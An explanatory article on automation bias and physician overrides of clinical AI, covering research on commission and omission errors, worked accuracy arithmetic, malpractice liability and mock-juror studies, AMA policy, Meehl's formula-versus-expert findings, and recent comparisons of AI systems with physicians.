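# When an AI system disagrees with a confident physician: automation bias, overrides and how to judge them

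## What counts as a disagreement, an override and automation bias

Physicians increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read medical images, warn of dangerous prescriptions or propose diagnoses. The physician and the system often agree. When they do not, the physician usually decides which answer to act on. Much of the research on that decision concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily and to discount evidence against it.

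Suppose a radiologist in a breast screening programme looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, from a woman with no symptoms and sees nothing wrong. The AI system marks a small patch of tissue on the same image as suspicious. The radiologist can recall the woman for further tests or send her the all-clear.

This is a disagreement case because her judgement and the AI's output differ. If she examines the marked patch, thinks it harmless and reports the scan as normal, she has overridden the AI. An override is a physician's decision to act against the AI's recommendation after seeing it, and the word implies no blame. For example, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave medical students a simulated system that showed a warning after they entered a risky drug. The students could remove the drug, or override the warning with a stated reason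 and prescribe it anyway. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, notes that clinicians routinely disable or ignore the alarms on monitoring devices. Clicking a warning away unread is not an override, even if a computer log records it as one, because the clinician has not weighed the warning.

Investigators judge whether the radiologist chose well against a reference standard, which is the test, follow-up or expert panel they use to decide what the right answer was. In this case it might be a biopsy, or the woman's health over the next two years. Many patients never get the decisive test, which makes overrides in ordinary practice hard to judge.

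A physician who acts on wrong advice from the AI makes a commission error, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the AI wrongly marked her image. A physician who fails to act because the AI gave no warning makes an omission error, as when a radiologist sees an unmarked image and misses a tumour she would have caught unaided. Omission errors are hard to study as disagreements, because a radiologist who reads unmarked images less carefully may never form a judgement that differs from the AI's.

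The opposite failing is automation neglect, which means giving an automated system's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Other terms for roughly the same thing include "disuse", "algorithm aversion" and "errors of dismissal".

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with one quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

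Goddard credits the term "automation bias" to a 1999 paper by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-workers, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already used it in a 1998 study of pilots in cockpits with electronic displays. They applied it to the omission and commission errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and here it means that the pilot stops checking the instruments because a machine is already checking them.

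Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that isolates the effect. Eighty students flew a desktop simulator, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but the gauges never would. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

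Researchers found the same pattern with clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians. Performance improved overall but got worse where the software failed. *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) with a focus on healthcare, concluded that most research showed better overall performance with decision support but often failed to recognise the new errors the software introduced. Goddard describes a 1999 study of two early diagnostic programs, in which consulting the program led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and to drop a correct diagnosis of their own in 6%.

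The clinical definition of automation bias remains close to the one used in aviation. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error counts as bias only if contradictory evidence was available. A radiologist who acts on an AI's false mark has made an error but has not shown bias if nothing in the image or the patient's notes would have revealed that the mark was false.

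They also distinguish a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, the user follows the system without checking easily available evidence; the radiologist recalls the woman without really looking at the patch. In the strong form, she looks, sees ordinary tissue, and recalls the woman anyway because she assumes the machine must have detected something she cannot see. Making her look harder might correct the weak form but would do little for the strong one. The two are not always easy to tell apart from outside, because a record that she opened the image at full size does not establish that she took in what it showed. Lyell and colleagues point to experiments in which people opened all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, an effect some researchers call "looking but not seeing".

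### Four ways a disagreement can end

When a physician and an AI system disagree on a yes/no question, such as whether to recall a patient, exactly one of them is right. The physician can either keep the original judgement or switch to the AI's answer, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Physician keeps the first judgement | Physician switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician was right** | Rightly kept: the override prevents an error by the AI | Wrongly switched: a commission error |
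| **AI was right** | Wrongly kept: the override discards good advice | Rightly switched: the AI corrects the physician |

Automation bias and automation neglect are tendencies, so a single outcome can't prove either one. They can be identified only by comparing physicians' decisions over many cases with what the evidence in those cases warranted. If an AI is right in nine out of ten disagreements and the physician can't tell which one it gets wrong, following it every time is still sensible, even though it will produce some commission errors.

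On open-ended questions, two people can name different diagnoses and both be wrong, or propose different drugs that would both work. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) each prescribed for 20 written scenarios, 520 cases in all, then saw computer advice and could change their answers. They did so in 22.5% of cases. A wrong prescription became right in 13.1% of all cases, and a right one became wrong in 5.2%. In the remaining switches, about 4% of cases, the prescription changed but whether it was correct did not.

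### Advice before or after the physician's own judgement

Goddard could sort her cases this way because she recorded each GP's answer before the advice appeared. In many systems, the AI's marks are already on the image when the radiologist opens it. The radiologist then makes no independent first judgement, so nobody can tell whether the AI changed the radiologist's answer in a given case.

Researchers can still measure errors under those conditions, but only by comparison. Lyell and colleagues had each student work through some scenarios with no decision support and others with support that was wrong, then compared the error rates. Students missed a prescribing error in 49.1% of the scenarios without support and in 77.8% of those where the software failed to alert them to it. The difference is good evidence that the missing alert changed what students did. But because students did not first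 answer the same scenarios unaided, it does not identify which students would have caught which error on their own.

The order may also change the judgement itself. Sánchez describes two patterns. In one, the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the AI's output as one more piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. In the other, the clinician starts from the output and settles disagreements by deferring to it. Psychologists call the pull of a starting point anchoring. Sánchez presents the two patterns as ends of a scale, not as observed types of clinician. Asking for a first answer could also have side effects, since a physician who has just committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to drop it. Override rates from the two arrangements are therefore not comparable. A clinic that shows the AI's answer first may record very few overrides because its physicians agree with the AI, or because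 they never formed a separate opinion that could conflict with it.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a physician and an AI each answer the same yes/no question for 1,000 patients, the physician first and without seeing the AI's answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right** | 840 | 40 |
| **Physician wrong** | 80 | 40 |

The AI is right in 920 cases (92%) and the physician in 880 (88%). They disagree in 120. In the 40 cases where both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, so there is no disagreement to reveal the error. The most that any way of choosing between their answers could achieve is therefore 960 correct cases (96%), which would require picking the right answer in every disagreement.

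Now show the physician the AI's answers, and assume she changes her mind only where the two differ. Let *b* be the share of the AI's 80 on which she yields, and *a* the share of her own 40 on which she holds firm. Then:

correct decisions = 840 + 80*b* + 40*a*

If she always follows the AI, *b* is 1, *a* is 0 and the total is 920, the same as the AI alone. If she never follows it, the total is her own 880. To beat the AI alone, she needs 80*b* + 40*a* to exceed 80. If she yields in 80% of the 80 cases where only the AI is right, she gets 64 of them right. She must then keep her own answer in more than 16 of the 40 cases where only she is right, so *a* must exceed 0.4. If she yields in only half of the 80, she can at best match the AI, even if she keeps her own answer in all 40.

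The pair can outperform the AI only if she can tell good advice from bad. If she switches at the same rate whether the AI is right or wrong, the total is between 880 and 920. Tossing a coin in every disagreement, for example, gives 900.

Goddard's GPs seem to have been close to that position. She set the advice to be right 70% of the time and randomised which scenarios got the wrong advice, which allows a rough estimate of both shares. The GPs began with about 262 right answers, of which about 79 would have received wrong advice. They abandoned 27 of those, or 34%, which makes *a* about 0.66. They began with about 258 wrong answers, of which about 181 would have received correct advice. They corrected 68 of those, or 38%, which makes *b* about 0.38. Goddard also observed that the GPs switched at similar rates for correct and incorrect advice. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, though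 copying the advice every time would have given them 70%. With the same two shares, the total in the 1,000-case example is about 897, better than the physician alone and worse than the AI. The sample was small and the software was a simulation from 2012, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but are no guide to what physicians do with current systems.

Scores of 92% for the AI and 88% for the physician don't settle whether overrides are mistakes, because very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same two scores. If both are right in 880 of 1,000 cases, only the AI is right in 40 and both are wrong in 80, then the physician is never right when the AI is wrong, and every override is a mistake. If instead both are right in 800 cases, only the AI in 120 and only the physician in 80, then they are never wrong together. Choosing perfectly between them would get all 1,000 cases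 right, while always following the AI would get 80 of them wrong.

Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as one error each. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and about 1.6 more per 1,000 were diagnosed between screening rounds. A reader who reported all of those mammograms as normal would have been more than 99% accurate and would have missed every cancer. Neither overall score is much help to the radiologist looking at the marked patch. She needs to know how often such a mark proves to be cancer when she herself sees nothing, and how much worse it would be to miss a tumour than to recall a healthy woman.

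## The view that the physician should decide

One view is that the radiologist should consider the AI's mark, decide for herself whether to recall the woman, and answer for the result. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, defended this position repeatedly in 2026. In June it adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop", meaning that AI should not deliver care without a physician's involvement.

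A physician who is less accurate than the AI on average might still be the right person to decide if she knows things about the patient that the AI does not, if she catches the AI's worst errors, or if patients need someone who can be held accountable for the decision.

### What the physician knows about the patient

Whyte said in a statement that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs" (TechTarget, *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*). A physician can examine the patient and ask about things that nobody entered in the record. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an AMA warning that a system may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A physician who talks to the patient may discover that the diagnosis no longer applies. But, as the AMA points out, she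 may have no way to verify what data the system used, so her extra knowledge helps only when she can tell that the AI lacked it.

The physician may also know what the patient wants. In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework of physicians' responsibilities, which include keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgement and making sure that AI tools are safe (TechTarget, *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*). The framework also calls for physicians to make decisions that "reflect each patient's unique circumstances, preferences, and goals" (quoted in Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

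Suppose the woman with the marked patch is 84, has severe heart failure and has told her doctor that she would refuse treatment for a small tumour. Even if the AI is right that the patch is cancer, leaving it alone may be the right decision. A study that used a biopsy as its reference standard would count that decision as an error.

Her wishes affect how the patch should be treated, though, not whether it is cancer. They give the physician a strong claim to choose the treatment but a much weaker one to overrule the AI's reading of the image. Replying to people who expect AI to outperform doctors, Whyte asked whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine at all, and answered, "I don't think it is." Even if he is right, that also doesn't settle which reading of the test to believe.

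### The physician as a check on the AI

AI systems sometimes fail on a large scale. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, an older, widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on patients outside its development data, it missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Doctors could still catch those cases if they watched their patients for signs of infection instead of waiting for the alarm.

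Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, defends human oversight as an ethical commitment in which the expert has both the authority to decide and responsibility for the decision. He discusses AI that classifies cells in bone marrow samples and explains why oversight could fail there. Pathologists do a demanding task under time pressure, using a system that has the authority of official approval. All three conditions encourage automation bias. Hospitals want the AI because specialists are scarce, but as it takes over routine samples, specialists get less practice at the skill they need to catch its errors. Gitau recommends showing the AI's confidence, making it easy to disagree with the AI and auditing its mistakes. The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how many errors physicians would catch under those arrangements.

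Opponents doubt that a physician's check is worth having once the AI is good enough. Ezekiel Emanuel, who co-wrote an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* opposing the view that the physician should decide, told Southwick that doctors who correct a highly accurate AI "can also introduce errors".

The AMA itself has moved some way towards making authority depend on performance. On October 13 it released a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance" (quoted in Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The framework also allows authority and oversight to change as the evidence changes.

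This fits a judgement about current systems better than it fits a permanent rule that AI may never decide, and Whyte prefaced his remark about the loop with "As it is today". On that reading, enough evidence about a particular task could justify letting the AI make the final decision on it.

### What rules on human oversight require

The World Health Organization (WHO) includes human autonomy among its ethical principles for AI in health. According to Gitau, this means that AI systems must preserve clinicians' ability to judge independently and that humans make the final decision. The principle is ethical guidance and is not legally binding on hospitals.

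The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, treats diagnostic AI as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use and disregard or reverse an output. It also names automation bias as a tendency that overseers should be able to keep in mind. Article 26 covers the hospitals and other organisations that use the systems. According to Cognizant, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

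These duties do not apply yet. An amending law came into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Once the Act's requirements apply, the radiologist must be able to override the AI. The Act doesn't specify when she should do so or imply that her answer is better. A hospital could comply even if its radiologists followed the AI's mark every time, provided they were competent, trained and free to do otherwise.

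In the United States, the physician's review is a reason for lighter regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an opinion article by an emergency physician who had joined an AI company, describes guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2026. The FDA does not regulate software as a medical device if it lets a physician independently review the basis for its recommendation. The article's example is a program that warns a doctor about a dangerous drug interaction before she signs a prescription. The FDA is relying on her to do some of the checking that it would otherwise do itself, and that checking may not happen if she dismisses the warning without reading it.

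### What mock jurors blame radiologists for

Patients can sue physicians and licensing boards can discipline them, but neither can do this to software. Supporters of physician authority argue that the physician should therefore decide, because the patient then has someone to question and the physician has a reason to be careful. But the threat of a lawsuit encourages good decisions only if physicians are held liable mainly for bad ones. Experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University suggest that whether the AI disagreed with the physician also influences jurors.

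Bernstein and colleagues presented mock jurors with simulated malpractice suits against a radiologist and published the results in *NEJM AI*. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two scenarios. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers compared cases in which the AI had flagged the abnormality with cases in which it had agreed with the radiologist that there was none. They also tested the effect of giving jurors data on the AI's error rate.

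When the AI had flagged the abnormality, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors sided with the plaintiff when they knew the AI's error rate.

Jurors may blame a radiologist for missing a brain bleed whatever the software found, so the effect of the AI's flag is measured by the gap between the conditions, not by the two percentages themselves. Bettelheim reports the direction of that gap and of the error rate's effect, but not the size of either.

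Jurors are not necessarily wrong to hold the flag against the radiologist, since a warning is evidence and she should take it seriously. How seriously depends on how often such warnings are right, which jurors don't usually see. Suppose the AI flags 100 head scans that a radiologist has read as normal, and five of them do contain a bleed. The positive predictive value of those flags is then 5%. If she overrides all 100, she is right 95 times, but a jury will only hear about a case from the other five, because the 95 patients have no missed bleed to sue over. Jurors who aren't told the error rate could easily assume that a flag almost always means a bleed.

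Even at 5%, they could reasonably ask whether she looked at the scan again. In other work, Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, although Bettelheim notes that doctors may not have time to do so.

In both scenarios the AI was right whenever it disagreed. Neither involves a physician who harms a healthy patient by following a false alarm, so the results do not show that agreeing with an AI is legally safe in general. They fit with other research on blame. Johns Hopkins researchers noted in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

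### What courts have decided

Mock verdicts don't set legal precedent, and real suits can settle before a jury hears them. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported in April that there had been no notable AI malpractice suits yet.

Whether that was true depends partly on what counts as AI. Bettelheim mentions a wrongful-death case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court and concerned a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That outcome concerned the developer and depended on a contract, so it doesn't settle whether a physician takes on extra liability by overriding an AI. It does illustrate how leaving the decision to the physician can favour a vendor, which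 supplies the advice while the contract leaves the responsibility with the doctor.

By contrast, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was talking about AI in general, and the Alabama case shows that a medical vendor may have a defence that other companies lack.

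### Following advice that the physician thinks is wrong

The mock verdicts give a physician a reason to follow an AI even when she doesn't believe it. Suppose the radiologist examines the marked patch and puts the chance of cancer, *p*, at 2%. Let *H* be the harm to the woman from a missed cancer and *h* the harm from a needless recall. Recalling her is the better choice when the expected harm of a miss, *pH*, exceeds the expected harm of a needless recall, (1 − *p*)*h*. That is the case when:

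*p* > *h* / (*H* + *h*)

If a missed cancer is 30 times as bad as a needless recall, recalling a woman is better only when her chance of cancer is above 1/31, or about 3.2%. A woman with a 2% chance is better off with the all-clear.

Now let *L* be the extra cost that the radiologist expects to bear herself if she misses a cancer that the AI had marked. A needless recall exposes her to no such cost. If she takes it into account, her threshold becomes:

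*p* > *h* / (*H* + *L* + *h*)

If *L* matters as much to her as *H*, the threshold falls to 1/61, or about 1.6%. She then recalls the patient, although she still thinks the patch is probably harmless and the all-clear would be better for the patient. The numbers are invented, but any positive value of *L* lowers the threshold.

This can be called defensive deference. It is a form of defensive medicine, in which clinicians order tests or treatments to protect themselves from lawsuits. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this because extra scans and examinations raise costs and make patients anxious.

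Automation bias affects what the radiologist checks or believes. A radiologist who defers defensively looks properly and keeps her own conclusion, but acts against it. In both cases, the hospital's records would show that the AI marked the patch and she recalled the patient. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to ask for her private estimate of the chance of cancer as well as her decision.

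The remedies differ too. Training a physician to examine the image more carefully won't help if she has already examined it and is deferring to the AI because she worries about what a jury might think. Experiments with written cases may miss this defensive deference, because nobody can sue the participants. Physicians who reject an AI's advice in a study might accept the same advice in a clinic.

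The legal pressure isn't always bad for patients. If the AI is more accurate than the physician, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a physician who always defers to it makes fewer mistakes than she would on her own, but she no longer catches the AI's errors. Bernstein's experiments measured jurors' reactions, so it's still unclear how often physicians defer because of legal pressure.

### The call for a liability shield

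The AMA wants to change the law to remove the legal pressure. On 9 November 2026 its House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Responsibility would pass to manufacturers and vendors, Bettelheim reports, and possibly to health systems that require physicians to use a product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

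That is a larger request than the AMA made in November 2023, when its principles called for limited physician liability in line with current legal approaches (reproduced in HIT Consultant, 2023). A framework of October 2026 split responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also criticized indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which make one party cover another's legal losses.

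The legal shield undercuts much of the argument that the physician should decide because patients can hold her to account, since it protects her both when she follows the AI and when she rejects its advice. The AMA can reply that accountability should depend on control. Its framework for agentic AI, as Kallur explains, assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A physician who can't check the data behind a recommendation has little control over errors in that data, so the principle supports protecting her if she follows it in good faith. It gives less support to protecting overrides, because rejecting the advice was her own choice. A better reason to protect overrides is that she may otherwise stop overriding the AI when she should.

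A shield could also weaken the incentive to check. If the law protected every physician who declined a recommendation, it would protect a radiologist who dismissed the mark without looking at the patch. A narrower law could protect only physicians who examined the finding and recorded why they disagreed. That would reward the double-checking that seems to matter to jurors, though it would take more of the radiologist's time.

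Patients could also lose out. Bettelheim lists obstacles to holding companies responsible, including the difficulty of proving fault in an opaque model and of dividing blame when several firms built the system. Compulsory insurance would help ensure that a company could pay, but the patient would still have to prove that the company was at fault. If the law protected the physician and the vendor's contract protected the vendor, an injured patient might have nobody to sue.

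A more modest reform would keep the physician liable but tell jurors how often the AI's flags are wrong. Bernstein's results suggest that this would make some verdicts more favorable to physicians, and the performance data the AMA demands would help provide the figures. Someone would have to collect figures specifically on cases where the AI and the physician disagree, because the AI's overall error rate is a poor guide to them. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

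## The view that the AI's answer should stand in routine cases

A second view puts the burden of proof on the physician. Once an AI has proved more accurate than physicians at a routine task, its answer stands unless the physician can give a specific reason why it doesn't fit this patient. A case is routine if the problem is common and there have been enough similar patients to measure how often the AI is right. The radiologist who thinks the marked patch is harmless would still have to recall the woman, unless the radiologist knew something the AI could not have taken into account.

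### Formulas against experts

The argument is much older than modern AI. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* examined two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, also called actuarial or mechanical prediction, a fixed formula turns the facts into an answer, so anyone who applies it gets the same result. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts.

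Those studies covered a narrow range of outcomes. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's observation that all but one of them concerned predicting success in training or schooling, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl thought it too early for a sweeping generalisation.

Later reviews favoured formulas over clinicians by a modest margin. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

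Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that part of the formula's advantage is consistency. An expert may judge the same facts differently on different days, which adds errors. A large language model (LLM) lacks the formula's consistency, because it can give different answers to the same question. The older research makes it plausible that physicians trust their own judgement too much, but only direct comparisons can establish whether a particular AI is better than physicians.

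### The broken leg

Meehl also described when an expert should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. The expert should ignore the prediction, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one is certain and will obviously keep him at home.

Broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the program lacks, also occur in medicine. A program that sets insulin doses may have no record that the patient has a stomach infection and has stopped eating. Her usual dose could then lower her blood sugar dangerously, and a physician who knows about the infection should override the program.

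Few exceptions are as clear as a broken leg. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are allowed to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong overrides outnumber their right ones. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its 100 errors involve a broken leg. An expert who overrides it only in those ten cases raises the total to 910. If she also overrides it in 40 cases that merely seem unusual to her, and the formula was right in 32 of them, she corrects eight more errors but introduces 32 new ones. The total falls to 886, which is lower than the 900 she would have reached by never overriding the formula.

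If both kinds of error are equally bad, a physician should override the AI's yes/no answer only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If one error is worse, she should sometimes override an answer that is probably right. With a recall threshold of about 3%, as in the earlier example, a radiologist who puts the chance of cancer at 5% should recall a woman whom the AI has cleared. A rule that the AI's answer should stand is easier to defend when that answer is the cautious one.

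### The case for AI alone

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla took the argument further in a *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They reject the common assumption that the best care will come from physicians with AI assistance and that AI on its own will be a cheap substitute. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks:

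- drawing out medically relevant information
- drawing up a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. This prediction goes beyond routine cases, since the five listed tasks aren't limited to ordinary patients.

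Two of the four authors could profit if they are right. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online care company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures. These interests are a good reason to check how well the studies they cite support the conclusion, though they don't make those studies wrong.

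Several of these studies deliberately used hard cases. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists (specialists in adult medicine) did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did in 56 difficult cases, but the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. These results suggest that AI can help with difficult diagnoses, but they are weaker evidence that it can help with sore throats and repeat prescriptions, which physicians may already handle well.

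In a 2023 trial closer to routine care, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin dose with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. Adjusting insulin is repetitive, and blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was right. But some of the gain may have come from more frequent adjustments, so the trial doesn't establish that the AI would be right if a physician disagreed with it about a dose.

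Regulators already allow something similar. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to tell adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. Within those limits, the AI's answer stands without a physician approving each dose.

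### Whether correction makes a better AI worse

Emanuel and his co-authors also claim that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, letting physicians correct its answers is likely to make them worse. They rely on pooled experiments in which adding a person to a more accurate AI lowered performance.

Medical Economics reports two of the essay's explanations. One is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. According to the essay, about 75% of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion resembles the older finding about too many exceptions. The other explanation is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. If physicians lose the skill to spot the AI's errors, their checks, though useful today, could later become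 harmful.

Neither explanation makes harm inevitable. In the broken-leg example, the expert who overrode the formula only for broken legs raised the number of correct cases from 900 to 910. Corrections do harm only if the wrong ones outnumber the right ones, and that depends on the physician and the task.

The essay also cites chess, where by 2017 computers playing alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. But chess players can see the whole board, and the result of the game shows who played better. A physician may know something that is missing from the record, and many patients never get a test that would show whether the physician or the AI was right.

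### Second opinions on emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, April 2026) is one of the broadest published comparisons of an AI with physicians. It reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, which dates from late 2024. Five used written cases, and most of the physicians' results came from earlier studies of the same material.

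The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are meant to be challenging, and put it first in 52%. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. On six other diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and the physicians scored 74%, but with so few cases the gap could have been due to chance. The model was not significantly better than physicians at listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss.

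The sixth experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. The AI and two experienced internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had produced them, and they could almost never tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

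| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead over the physicians was largest when the least information was available. At triage, it was right for nine more patients than the better physician. By admission, it led by only two, and the differences at that stage were not statistically significant.

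The AI and the physicians both worked only from the text of the record. That made it a fair test of reading a record, but it deprived the physicians of information they would normally have, such as how distressed the patient looked. According to the paper, emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs treatment first and who should be admitted, so a list of diagnoses covers only part of their job.

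Because the researchers picked patients at random, the cases were more ordinary than the journal's puzzles. But every patient was eventually admitted, so the sample left out the people the department treated and sent home, who make up much of its routine work.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the *Science* paper, called the model superhuman in every experiment. The *Science* paper drops that word and calls for trials with real patients.

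### An AI agent in a simulated hospital

MIRA does more of a doctor's work. It is an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on its own. Jakob Kather's team in Dresden presented it in *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (*Nature*, June 2026). MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record, where it can choose from more than 85,000 actions, including tests, prescriptions and admissions, according to The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis*. It takes the patient's history by messaging a second AI program, which answers from a real patient's notes.

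Across 311 cases, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8% and the physicians' was 78.1%, Hindustan Times reports. According to the referees' reports that *Nature* published with the paper, the physicians in the first submitted manuscript assessed the cases under the same conditions as the AI, and the system returned no result if either requested a test that the real patient had never had.

The referees objected to the choice of physicians. Of the six in that manuscript, four were residents, who were still training, two were subspecialists, and none was certified in emergency medicine. The published version, TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), refers to physician comparison "groups", so the team may have added physicians before publication.

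One referee also thought that some of the scoring favoured the AI. In the first manuscript, MIRA matched 94.6% of the drugs that patients had been taking before admission, and the physicians matched 5.1%. The AI had instructions to list every drug, while a physician could write "continue home meds", which is normal in a hospital but scored zero. The gap is therefore very weak evidence about who would have prescribed more safely.

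MIRA's cases were closer to routine than the journal's puzzles. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer, and the team excluded patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous. But it could do so only because it knew how each case had ended. A doctor examining someone with stomach pain doesn't yet know whether it is a clear case of appendicitis.

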